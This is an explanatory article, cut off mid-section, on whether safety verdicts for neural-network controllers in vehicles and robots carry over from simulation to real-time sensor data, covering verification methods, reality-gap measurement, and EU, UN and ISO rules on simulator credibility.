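# Whether safety analysis of learned controllers carries over from simulation to real-time sensor data

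## What a safety analysis claims, and what changes on live sensor data

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, that has learned from data or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into actions, such as a steering angle or a drug dose. Nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every situation, so engineers put it through a safety analysis, which is any method that judges whether the controlled system stays out of dangerous states. The result is "safe", "unsafe" or a probability, and it applies either to one test case or to the whole system.

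Most safety verdicts on learned controllers come from simulation, because a simulator can reproduce a rare hazard a thousand times overnight, while a road test exposes bystanders to the failures engineers are looking for. In service, the controller works on a real-time data stream. Readings arrive continuously, with noise, gaps and delays, and the software must process them before a deadline. Engineers and regulators disagree about how far to trust a simulated verdict under these conditions, and about what further validation would justify that trust.

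### A car that steers by laser

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) worked with a model racing car that drives along a corridor and takes a right-angle turn. Its only sensor is a lidar, which measures distances by laser. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees, but most of their networks used 21 of them. The network receives a scan ten times a second and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle is fixed and the car's top speed is about 2.4 metres per second, so it travels at most about 24 centimetres between scans.

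The network learned to steer by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulated corridor and receiving a numerical reward. It gained 10 points for each step without a crash, lost a small amount for sharp steering, and lost 100 points for hitting a wall. The safety requirement is that the car must never come within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run.

The car and its controller form a closed loop. Each steering command moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next scan, so a slightly poor command early in the run alters all later readings. An open-loop test feeds the network a fixed recording and compares its commands with reference answers. Because those commands don't move the car, the test cannot show whether a small error dies out or grows into a collision. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, found a similar problem when they ran three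 network designs on a 1:16-scale car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and track. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions in the lane differed, so comparing steering alone would have wrongly suggested that simulation and reality agreed.

### Four kinds of safety analysis

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the main families of methods, and the model car can illustrate each one.

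In scenario testing, the engineer runs the car through chosen situations and watches for violations. When failures are rare, most random trials find none, so a search algorithm chooses the situations instead. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the task formally. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances (a noisy ray, a slippery patch), $f(x)$ the resulting path, and $\psi$ the set of paths that meet the safety requirement. Falsification is the search for any $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$. A cost function guides the search. For the car, a natural choice is the smallest distance to a wall, which the algorithm tries to reduce below 0.3 metres. A variant looks for the failure with the highest likelihood $p(x)$.

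Falsification searches for a counterexample, which shows that the simulated car can fail but not how often. The search also tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes this drawback when comparing falsification with methods that estimate a failure rate. If the search finds no counterexample, the reliability of a "safe" verdict depends on how thorough the search was.

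Statistical bounds address the rate. The target is the failure probability

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

the share of runs that break the requirement when disturbances occur as often as $p$ prescribes. If $n$ independent runs all end safely, then with 95% confidence $P_{\text{fail}}$ lies below roughly $3/n$, so 300 clean runs support a bound of one per cent. The bound holds for the disturbances that $p$ describes and for no others. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used checks of this family on controllers for a pole balanced on a cart and for a quadrotor drone. The operating regions they obtained were about 6 and 224 times as large as mathematically certified ones. Part of that gain presumably reflects the weaker promise: a statistical check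 tolerates a small chance of error, and a certificate does not.

A reachability proof covers every run that begins in a given strip of starting positions. The software works out the range of distances each lidar ray could return, then the range of steering commands the network could give, then the range of positions and headings a tenth of a second later, and so on to the end of the run. The tools generally can't compute these ranges exactly, so they compute slightly larger ones. If none of the position ranges comes within 0.3 metres of a wall, no start in the strip can lead to a violation in the model. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the enlargement alone may have brought it that close. Lidar makes this problem worse because, for a ray almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty in the measured distance. Ivanov and colleagues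 therefore cut their 20-centimetre starting range into strips of half a centimetre or less and analysed each one separately.

Some proofs don't use a hand-written model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys methods that derive guarantees directly from measurements, which are noisy in some cases. The measurements, rather than a model, then have to match operating conditions.

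A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. It continually updates its assessment of the next few moments. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design by Musau and colleagues in which a fast reachability calculation checks whether the system could soon reach an unsafe state. If so, control passes to a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers trust. Other monitors output a number. The one in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses camera images to predict a calibrated chance of staying safe, which means that about 90% of the moments given a 90% chance turn out safe.

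All four kinds depend on assumptions about the surroundings, such as how slippery the floor is and how often a sensor ray fails. The University of York's guidance *Verification of the learned model* lists stating and checking such assumptions among the difficulties of every verification approach.

### Three claims in the word "generalise"

Asking whether a safety analysis carries over to live data can mean asking about the controller, the verdict or the method. The controller carries over if the real car is as safe as the simulated one. The verdict carries over if what the analysis concluded in simulation is also true of the real car. The method carries over if the analysis can run on live readings in real time, using only the information a real car has.

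The controller's safety and the correctness of the analysis can change independently. Suppose an engineer concludes from simulation that the car crashes in fewer than 10% of runs. If the simulated car crashes in 1% of runs and the real car in 6%, the real car crashes six times as often, but the conclusion is still correct. Or suppose the car crashes from five of a hundred starting positions in simulation and from a different five in reality. The overall crash rate is the same, but the verdicts for ten of the hundred positions are wrong.

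A reachability proof might hold for the physical car and still be too slow to use as a live check. The proofs by Ivanov and colleagues took more than an hour per strip, while a new scan arrives every tenth of a second. A fast check that gives the wrong answer is more worrying. When a laser ray glances off a shiny surface, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction. This fault caused many of the crashes when the same researchers drove their real car. A monitor that used such readings uncorrected could return "safe" within a few milliseconds while the car headed for a glass door.

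### What a live stream adds

Noise is the most familiar difference, and simulators often include some. Missing readings are harder to handle because they may look like valid ones. The model car's lidar returns its maximum range when it detects nothing, so a lost ray and an open corridor produce the same number. Even before driving the car, Ivanov and colleagues had to cap the range at 5 metres because their unit was unreliable beyond that, and drop the outermost rays because of hardware trouble.

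A stale reading is correct but old. At full speed, a scan that is one cycle late shows the corridor from 24 centimetres back, which is most of the 0.3-metre margin. Latency is the delay between a reading and the action based on it, and jitter is the variation in that delay. Calibration drifts without any single reading looking wrong. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, every ray lands about five centimetres to the side at a distance of three metres.

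Live data also makes the analyst's work harder because it comes without ground truth. A simulator knows the true state of its world, so it can label every run as safe or unsafe and every distance estimate as right or wrong. Stocco and colleagues could not read the physical car's lane position, so they trained a second network to estimate it from camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width. Laboratories can recover the true state with motion-capture cameras around the track, but public roads have none. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* leaves the burden of labelling data for learned monitors to future work.

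Engineers cannot repeat a live run exactly. Light and battery charge change between runs, and Koopman and Wagner point out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that nondeterministic algorithms make tests non-repeatable even without changes in the surroundings. In a paired test, engineers run the same case in simulation and on the physical system and compare the results. Because live runs vary, a mismatch in a single pair may be due to chance.

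### The gap, the shift and the stated conditions

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real run. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, split it by origin. A perception gap arises where simulated sensors fail to reproduce real ones, and an actuation gap arises where the simulated vehicle responds differently from the real one to the same command. Both contribute to a behaviour gap, which is the difference in what the controlled vehicle does.

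Distribution shift is a change in how often different inputs occur between the data used for analysis and the data met in operation. Unlike the reality gap, it can degrade a controller's performance entirely within simulation. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) evaluates a type of driving controller that looks highly reliable under its training conditions, typically one road surface and one initial state. Over 1,152 trials across a wider range of conditions, the share of acceptable runs fell to 16.9%. Every trial took place in the same simulator, CARLA, so the reality gap did not contribute to the drop.

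Developers state an operational design domain to limit the shift they are responsible for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on place, weather and time of day. For the model car, it might be dry corridors with right-angle turns and no glass. The domain specifies which conditions are allowed but not how often each occurs, so test cases can all fall within a domain that includes rain and still contain far too little of it.

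Several setups fall between pure simulation and a real drive, with part of the system real and the rest simulated.

| Test type | Real part | Simulated part |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's code | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The code and the computer it will run on | Signals to and from that computer |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The vehicle and its motion | Some or all of the surroundings, usually including sensor readings |
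| Mixed reality | The vehicle and its live sensor stream | Objects inserted into that stream |

Researchers use test labels loosely. Stocco and colleagues apply "hardware-in-the-loop" to a real vehicle on a real road, which the Commission's definitions would not count as simulation. Checking which parts of a test were physical is safer than relying on its label.

### False confidence and false alarms

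A gap between simulator and world can make a safety verdict wrong in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than reality, so that real failures never show up in it. A false alarm is a failure that exists only in the simulator. False confidence puts people at risk, while false alarms mostly waste engineering time, although a team that keeps changing its controller to fix failures caused by the simulator may well make it worse on the road.

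The same simulator can understate some failures and overstate others. Stocco and colleagues corrupted camera images with effects such as blur, noise and simulated weather, then scored how badly each of 285 configurations failed in simulation and on a physical car. The scores agreed in 58% of configurations. The physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. With adversarial images, which an attacker computes to mislead the network, 16 of 36 configurations did worse in simulation and none did worse on the physical car. Because the scores grade severity, a mismatch does not always mean that the car passed in one setting and failed in the other. Still, a single safety margin would not correct a simulator that errs in both directions depending on the disturbance.

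Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues mapped, 107 compared sensor data or perception between simulation and a reference, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A safety analysis can reach different verdicts on a simulated image and a photograph even when the two look very similar.

### Four views on what to do

One view is that safety results from simulation can be trusted once the simulator has passed a demanding qualification. A second is that engineers should measure the gap between simulation and the real system, then allow a matching margin so that the guarantee still holds on the real system. This is the aim of the simulation-gap functions in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026). A third view relies mainly on checking safety while the system runs, with a monitor and a backup controller ready to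 act. The fourth is that only a long record of real operation can show how safe a system is.

Many practitioners combine simulation with real-world testing. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible, validate their vehicles through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring performance after deployment.

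## The case for qualifying the simulator

Regulators and developers who want simulated evidence to count point first to the limits of physical tests. Testers cannot send a child running in front of a moving car, so test tracks use soft dummies, and every run takes time to set up. Suppose a manufacturer runs a pedestrian-crossing test with ten car speeds, ten walking speeds, ten distances at which the pedestrian appears, five levels of road grip and five levels of light. At ten minutes a run, a track crew would need about 520 eight-hour days to cover all 25,000 combinations, and might have to start again after a major software update. A bank of computers could simulate the same runs overnight.

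The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles makes this breadth hard to avoid. Manufacturers must show that the vehicle is safely controlled even in untested conditions that can occur within its operational design domain. Approval may draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but not on simulation alone. Simulation already plays a large part in practice, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, which quotes a policy lead at the developer Wayve placing it "at the core of any credible safety case".

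Advocates of this view hold that a team can find out what a given simulator gets right, write that down, and use it only for that. Few of them would call any simulator accurate in general. The result of the European assessment is meant to "define the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". Advocates can add that refusing simulated evidence does not produce physical evidence, so the rare hazards would go unexamined until one occurred in traffic.

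### A credibility assessment, step by step

The European rule has a chapter on the credibility of a simulation toolchain, the set of simulation programs that a manufacturer uses together. For example, the manufacturer of an automated taxi that drives a fixed route at up to 50 km/h might want to use simulation to show that the taxi stops for pedestrians.

The team starts with the intended use. It states the test objective, explains how the simulated results will support it, and lists the modelling assumptions and the limits that follow from them. It must also justify how far simulated and real results may differ. The regulation sensibly sets no figure for this, since an error of half a metre matters little if the taxi stops five metres short of a crossing but a great deal if it is parking. The amount of scrutiny depends on how badly a wrong result could hurt someone and how strongly the simulated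 results influence the driving system, so a brake model would need the full assessment while some minor tools need none.

Before comparing the simulator with reality, the team checks that the software does what its designers intended. It looks for programming errors, estimates the numerical error from rounding and from dividing time into steps, and runs a sensitivity analysis, in which it changes each input slightly to see which ones affect the result most. Those inputs need the most careful calibration. In a braking simulation, tyre grip is likely to be one of them.

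Validation against the real world can begin with models of single components, such as the brakes, the tyres, the camera and the weather, and then move to combinations of them. Testing components separately guards against errors that cancel each other out. If the simulated camera detects pedestrians too early and the simulated brakes are too weak, the simulated taxi may stop where the real one does, but the two will no longer match once conditions change. The regulation lists validation of the subsystems, the vehicle, the sensors and the integrated system, but a manufacturer may choose to do only one of the four.

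For the comparison, the team picks measures such as the object detection rate, the vehicle's position and speed over time, or when braking begins. During the earlier analysis, it sets a threshold for acceptable agreement, and it must then show that the simulator meets this threshold. It must also document which measurements it used and how it fitted the models to them.

The team next estimates the uncertainty in its inputs, its model parameters and the structure of its models, and passes these uncertainties through the simulation to see how much the output varies. If measurements put the taxi's braking at between 7.5 and 8.5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 50 km/h is between 11.3 and 12.9 metres, and a cautious engineer would plan for 12.9. The regulation requires manufacturers to add safety margins according to the size of this uncertainty. They should also separate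 variation that they can only estimate, such as differences between patches of asphalt, from uncertainty that more measurement would reduce.

Version control matters because a change to the tyre model can alter a safety verdict even when the taxi itself hasn't changed. The manufacturer therefore has to store every toolchain version that produced data for certification and link each result to the version and settings used. Simulations with random elements must be exactly repeatable.

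All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The authority may also physically test the complete toolchain, and it must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests on the vehicle. These cover any of the following situations that the operational design domain includes: a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and a lead vehicle braking to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more.

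The value of an audit depends on who does it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes after deployment. A safety case is a manufacturer's written argument that its vehicle is safe. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft UN rules, warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent evaluation. The same could happen to a simulation handbook if no outsider tests it against a vehicle.

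### What a match on dry roads licenses

Suppose the taxi's manufacturer runs braking tests on dry asphalt at speeds from 30 to 50 km/h. In every run the simulated stopping distance falls within half a metre of the measured one. From 50 km/h, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, the simulated distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{(13.9\ \text{m/s})^2}{2 \times 8\ \text{m/s}^2} \approx 12.1\ \text{m}.$$

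Allowing for the half-metre error, the taxi should stop within 12.6 metres. If the brakes engage 15 metres before a pedestrian, the taxi should stop with at least 2.4 metres to spare, so the track tests support the simulator's "safe" result.

Dry-road tests cannot show whether the simulator correctly predicts stopping distance on a wet road, where braking falls to 5 metres per second squared and the taxi would need 19.3 metres. They also don't test when braking begins, because the test driver or a script gives the command. In service, a neural network gives the command, and it must first find the pedestrian in live sensor readings. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds between reading and braking would add 2.8 metres at this speed, more than the margin.

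| Claim about the taxi | Does the dry braking match support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It stops within 12.6 m from 50 km/h on dry asphalt once the brakes engage | Yes | None, for the loads and tyres in the tests |
| It stops in time on wet asphalt | No | Braking tests on wet surfaces |
| It notices a pedestrian at dusk early enough | No | Detection results on real and simulated scenes at dusk |
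| Its own computer reacts in time to live readings | No | Timing tests on that computer with a realistic sensor stream |
| It is safe on the whole route | No | All of the above, and evidence that the test cases represent the route |

A manufacturer could truthfully report only "simulator validated against track tests" and leave most of the table blank. This is the practical reason for requiring manufacturers to record a simulator's scope as well as its accuracy.

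### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The two UN texts on automated driving extend this approach beyond Europe. On 24 June 2026, twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, with three abstentions. The approved version included a late amendment on automated driving systems, *ADS* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For the taxi, the manufacturer would have to record the dry surface and the range of speeds.

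UN Regulation No. 185 is the companion text for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors check that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (virtual, track and real-world tests) is sufficient to support the claims in the safety case. A gap in the simulator's scope therefore need not prevent approval if track or road tests fill it. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has an interest in stressing this point, but the quoted wording supports it.

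Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object by the end of January 2027. The global regulation has no direct force in national law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and may give notice that it cannot. The European rule already applies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, up from 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, but did not change the chapter on simulation credibility.

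The UN texts leave assessors considerable discretion. In a session report attached to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The guidance document, a version of which went to the UN forum in November 2026, is meant to make interpretation more uniform and covers simulation credibility. Until common practice develops, two authorities could plausibly review the same handbook and disagree about whether the simulator is good enough.

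### The first international qualification scheme

In the same month, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, the complete simulated settings in which driving systems are tested. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the project. The scheme can support the evidence a manufacturer submits under Regulation No. 185, Highways News reports, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

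Qualification covers three levels: the simulator's performance, its development process, and how people use it. For the taxi, performance would include how closely simulated stopping distances match real ones, and the development process would include code checks and version control. Usage is a separate level because even an accurate, carefully built simulator of dry roads gives misleading results if someone uses it for rain.

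The scope includes open-loop and closed-loop tests, from pure software up to set-ups with real hardware or a real vehicle. ISO's scope statement excludes the validation of individual simulation models, "such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models", and any evaluation of the driving system itself. A manufacturer could therefore qualify its environment and still need separate evidence that the lidar model inside it behaves like a real lidar. This is a large exclusion for learned controllers. For example, the sensor model determines whether a simulator reproduces the reflections that misled Ivanov and colleagues' model car. The European rule can fill this gap because its component validation has a place for that evidence, but only if the manufacturer chooses to validate the sensor model.

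The scheme may also need extending soon. Wayve's policy lead welcomed it but hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods. These presumably include neural-network simulators, whose errors are harder to trace to a particular assumption than those of a hand-built brake model.

### When the signals match and the verdicts don't

A simulator can match the physical vehicle on every signal the team compares and still give the wrong safety verdict. The team may have compared the wrong quantity, as with the steering angles of Stocco and colleagues' small car. Even comparing the right quantity may not be enough, because the verdict depends on whether the vehicle crosses a threshold. If the taxi stops 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian in simulation and 20 centimetres too late on the road, the verdicts are opposite even though the stopping points differ by 40 centimetres, which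 is within the half-metre tolerance.

How often simulator error changes a verdict depends on the choice of test cases. If simulated runs end anywhere from five metres short of the pedestrian to five metres past, spread evenly, an error of up to half a metre could change the verdict in at most a tenth of them. A falsification search, however, looks for runs with the smallest clearance, so most of the runs it tests may fall inside the half-metre band, where simulator error could make a collision look like a near miss or the reverse. A more effective search therefore makes the results more sensitive to small errors in the simulator.

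Supporters of qualification have a fair answer to part of this. A simulator's credibility should be judged for a particular claim. If the claim is that the taxi stops before the pedestrian, the team should compare final clearances in simulated and real runs and add a margin for the error it finds. With a margin of half a metre, a simulated run that ends 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian would not count as safe. The European rule also suggests measures such as time to collision and the start of braking, which are closer to a safety outcome than raw sensor signals are. The authority's physical tests provide further evidence that does not depend on the simulator.

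The answer works well for stopping distance, where the error is a length and an engineer can add a margin to cover it. It works less well for perception. If the network recognises a simulated pedestrian and misses a real one, the taxi never starts to brake, and half a metre of margin will not help. For perception, engineers have to compare outcomes by running each case both in simulation and on the real vehicle, then counting how often both runs end safely, both end badly, or the two differ. The European rule permits such a count but does not require one. Physical tests of the vehicle check the simulator only when somebody also runs the same cases in simulation.

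Under the UN rules, the follow-up tests might also be virtual. Assessors can order confirmatory tests, and SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting proposal from the engineering association, says these are meant to verify that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), another proposal, would let assessors run them virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. A virtual rerun can expose a badly reported result or a poorly chosen scenario, but if it uses the manufacturer's simulator, it will repeat any errors in how that simulator models the world.

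A simulator is harder still to validate for rare hazards, which are the reason for using simulation but often have no physical test to compare with. Under the European rule, manufacturers should choose validation scenarios that let them extrapolate the simulator's performance to situations they never checked. If the simulator matches physical tests on wet and dry roads, its predictions for damp roads are believable, but there is much less reason to trust its predictions for black ice.

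Live sensor readings can also arrive late or go missing. The credibility chapter mentions noise, bias and sampling rate as qualities of the data behind a model, but not late or missing readings. Elsewhere, the regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that perception withstands faulty sensor data. Still, a team that left delay off its list of uncertainties could end up with a well-documented simulator in which every reading arrives on time.

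Regulators are still debating how much to rely on simulated evidence. At a UN workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, British and European officials proposed an approach based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the unresolved questions include what levels of credibility to define, how to handle uncertainties and safety margins, and what qualifications authorities should need to judge a simulator.

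## The case for measuring the gap and carrying a guarantee across it

Control theorists and statisticians accept a simulator that is inaccurate, even badly so, provided someone has measured a limit on its error and the safety analysis allows for an error that large. The taxi's half-metre margin was a simple example. To turn such a margin into a guarantee, the team has to choose its tests at random, so that it can state a confidence level, and then repeat the safety analysis with that error included.

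### How many paired tests are enough

Suppose the team runs $N$ paired braking tests and records how far apart the simulated and real taxis stop in each. The team wants to know how often a future test will produce a difference larger than $L$, the largest difference in those $N$ tests.

Let $e$ be the share of such surprises that the team can accept, and let $q$ be the difference that exactly a share $e$ of all possible tests exceeds. If $L$ is at least $q$, the team has what it wants. It goes wrong only if $L$ is smaller than $q$, and for that to happen every one of the $N$ tests must have come out below $q$. A single random test does so with probability $1-e$, and $N$ independent tests all do so with probability $(1-e)^N$. The team can therefore state, with confidence

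$$1-(1-e)^N,$$

that no more than a share $e$ of future tests will exceed $L$. For $e = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, $N$ must satisfy $0.99^N \le 0.05$, and the smallest such number is 299.

| Share of future tests that may exceed $L$ | Paired tests for 95% confidence | Paired tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the quality of the simulator, so a bad simulator needs no more tests than a good one. But a bad simulator produces a larger $L$, and if $L$ is large enough, the analysis can no longer show that anything is safe.

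To use $L$, the team repeats the analysis and counts a simulated run as safe only if the taxi stops with more than $L$ to spare. A real collision then requires either a simulated clearance of $L$ or less, or a gap larger than $L$, so

$$P(\text{real collision}) \le P(\text{simulated clearance} \le L) + P(\text{gap} > L).$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.7 metres, and 299 fresh simulated runs all end with more than 0.7 metres of clearance. Each term on the right is then at most 1% with 95% confidence, so the real collision rate is at most 2% with at least 90% confidence. The team can do enough simulated runs overnight to bring the bound on the first term close to zero, but only more paired tests will lower the bound on the second.

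Measuring the gap is worthwhile only when the paired tests are cheaper or safer than full runs of the finished controller, or when the team can reuse them. This is because the 299 paired tests include 299 real runs, and if none of those ended in a collision, they support a bound of 1% without a simulator. Often at least one of these conditions holds. For example, the team can measure how the taxi responds to steering and braking commands in an empty car park, then reuse the resulting $L$ for every controller it tries afterwards.

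### Two robots and a deliberately crude model

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) gave an early statement of this method and tested it on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a shared robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged walking robot. The simulator for both was a unicycle model, which treats the robot as a point that moves forward and turns. This model was clearly inaccurate for the walking robot because it leaves out the legs.

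To measure the gap, the researchers sent each robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its new position and heading with the model's prediction a fraction of a second later. In the Robotarium, 600 such comparisons gave an $L$ of 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading. According to the formula, with 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of further comparisons should exceed this value. The full set of 2,400 comparisons confirmed this. The walking robot had only 100 comparisons, so its limit was 3% instead of 0.5%.

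They then added a random error of up to $L$ to every step of the unicycle model and looked for controllers that could reach a goal without hitting obstacles in this noisier model. They accepted a controller once they had 95% confidence that its chance of success there was at least 99%. On the real robots, with no further tuning, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised runs in the Robotarium and all 10 on the walking robot.

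That is a good result for such a crude model, but it comes from few runs. Forty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%.

The theory is also limited because $L$ bounds the error of a single step, and a run could last 200 steps. If each step's error had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding $L$, about 63% of full-length runs would contain at least one such error. A single one will rarely cause a crash, but the formal guarantee no longer covers the run. For $L$ to hold throughout 99% of such runs, a simple worst-case calculation requires an $e$ of 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 comparisons to establish.

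Drawing the errors at random may also make the noisy model too easy. Random errors to the left and right mostly cancel, so over 200 steps they typically add up to less than $15L$. A robot with a misaligned wheel errs in the same direction at every step, and its errors could add up to $200L$. A reachability proof would cover this case because it assumes the worst error at every step, but would also reject many controllers that are safe in practice.

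### Comparing whole runs

Comparing complete runs is one way around the problem of accumulating steps. Engineers often write safety requirements for whole runs in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay 0.3 metres from the wall" or "brake within half a second of detecting a pedestrian". A run that meets the requirement gets a positive robustness score, which grows with the margin.

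Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap in this score. If the worst average score in simulation is 0.5, and the average difference between simulated and real scores is never more than 0.2, then the worst average score on the real robot is at least 0.3. To find the worst simulated average and the largest average difference, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past tests and picks the next one where a bad result looks plausible. This can take far fewer real runs than random sampling, but it relies on scores changing smoothly with the test conditions. That is doubtful around contact, where a slight change in conditions can make a robot clip a kerb and fall instead of clearing it.

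Comparing scores or positions moment by moment can exaggerate a difference in timing. Suppose the taxi's real brakes engage 0.05 seconds later than the simulated ones, and braking jumps almost at once from zero to 8 metres per second squared. For those 0.05 seconds the two decelerations differ by the full 8, although their curves have the same shape.

The Skorokhod metric treats shape and timing separately. It allows one run to be stretched or shifted in time, as long as events keep their order, and charges for the amount of shifting. For two runs $x$ and $y$,

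$$d(x,y)=\inf_{r}\ \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\ \ \sup_t \|x(t)-y(r(t))\|\Big),$$

where $r$ ranges over the permitted retimings. The first term is the largest shift in time, the second is the largest difference in value that remains, and the metric picks the retiming that makes the worse of the two as small as possible. The two brake signals are therefore only 0.05 apart. Somebody has to decide how many metres or metres per second squared should count as much as one second, and the answer depends on that choice.

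A bound $\delta$ on this distance, known as trace conformance, lets a temporal-logic verdict transfer from one run to the other if the engineer first tightens the requirement. Limits on values tighten by $\delta$, and limits on the time between two events tighten by $2\delta$ because each event may move by $\delta$. With a $\delta$ of 0.05, if the simulated taxi brakes within 0.4 seconds of detecting a pedestrian, the real one is guaranteed to brake within 0.5 seconds.

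The Skorokhod metric suits live sensor data well because it accounts for timing errors such as latency and jitter. Researchers have measured Skorokhod distances between track tests and simulations of them, and a team could take the largest distance in 299 random pairs as its $\delta$. The metric can be too strict, though. If the simulated car passes an obstacle on the left and the real one passes it on the right, the distance is large even though both runs are safe.

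### Bounding the error in camera images

Perception errors arise in the camera image, where a margin in metres does not apply. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to bound the error in the image itself. They trained a second network to generate camera images from the vehicle's position and heading, plus ten random numbers that stand for everything else, such as lighting and road texture.

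A reachability proof can then include the image generator and cover, at each step, every steering command that the generator's possible images could trigger. The proof applies to the real vehicle if every real image is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of some image the generator can produce. It also assumes the vehicle's motion is known, so the actuation gap would need a separate bound.

Ma and colleagues ran the proof from 2,000 random starting states. Their statistical bound subtracts about three percentage points from the share that passes, so the guarantee would be only 97% even if every start passed. The formula for paired tests would give 99.85%, but it applies only if no start fails.

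The assumption about images is harder to accept because it concerns the worst real image, whereas Ma and colleagues checked the average error on a set of test images. A generator with a low average error could still be unable to produce anything like low sun on a wet road. They could have used the largest error in 299 random test photographs instead, which would cover 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, that would still allow an exception about every ten seconds.

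They also tested the method on a one-tenth-scale physical car in a miniature city, after adapting the generator with 400 photographs they had labelled by hand. The controller followed its lane well, but its images were greyscale and measured 8 by 16 pixels. Such images can show the edges of a lane but hardly a pedestrian.

### Steering clear of places where simulators disagree

Collecting real data may be impossible before the first deployment. Developers often respond with domain randomisation, training the controller in many copies of a simulator that differ in friction, mass or motor strength. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a controller trained this way can meet its safety limit in simulation and still be unsafe on the real system.

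Their analysis assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and discounts later costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The expected real cost is then at most

$$\text{average simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times \text{average one-step mismatch},$$

where $L_C$ measures how strongly a small change in the vehicle's state can change its future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the fraction equals 99 times $L_C$, so small errors in each step count heavily.

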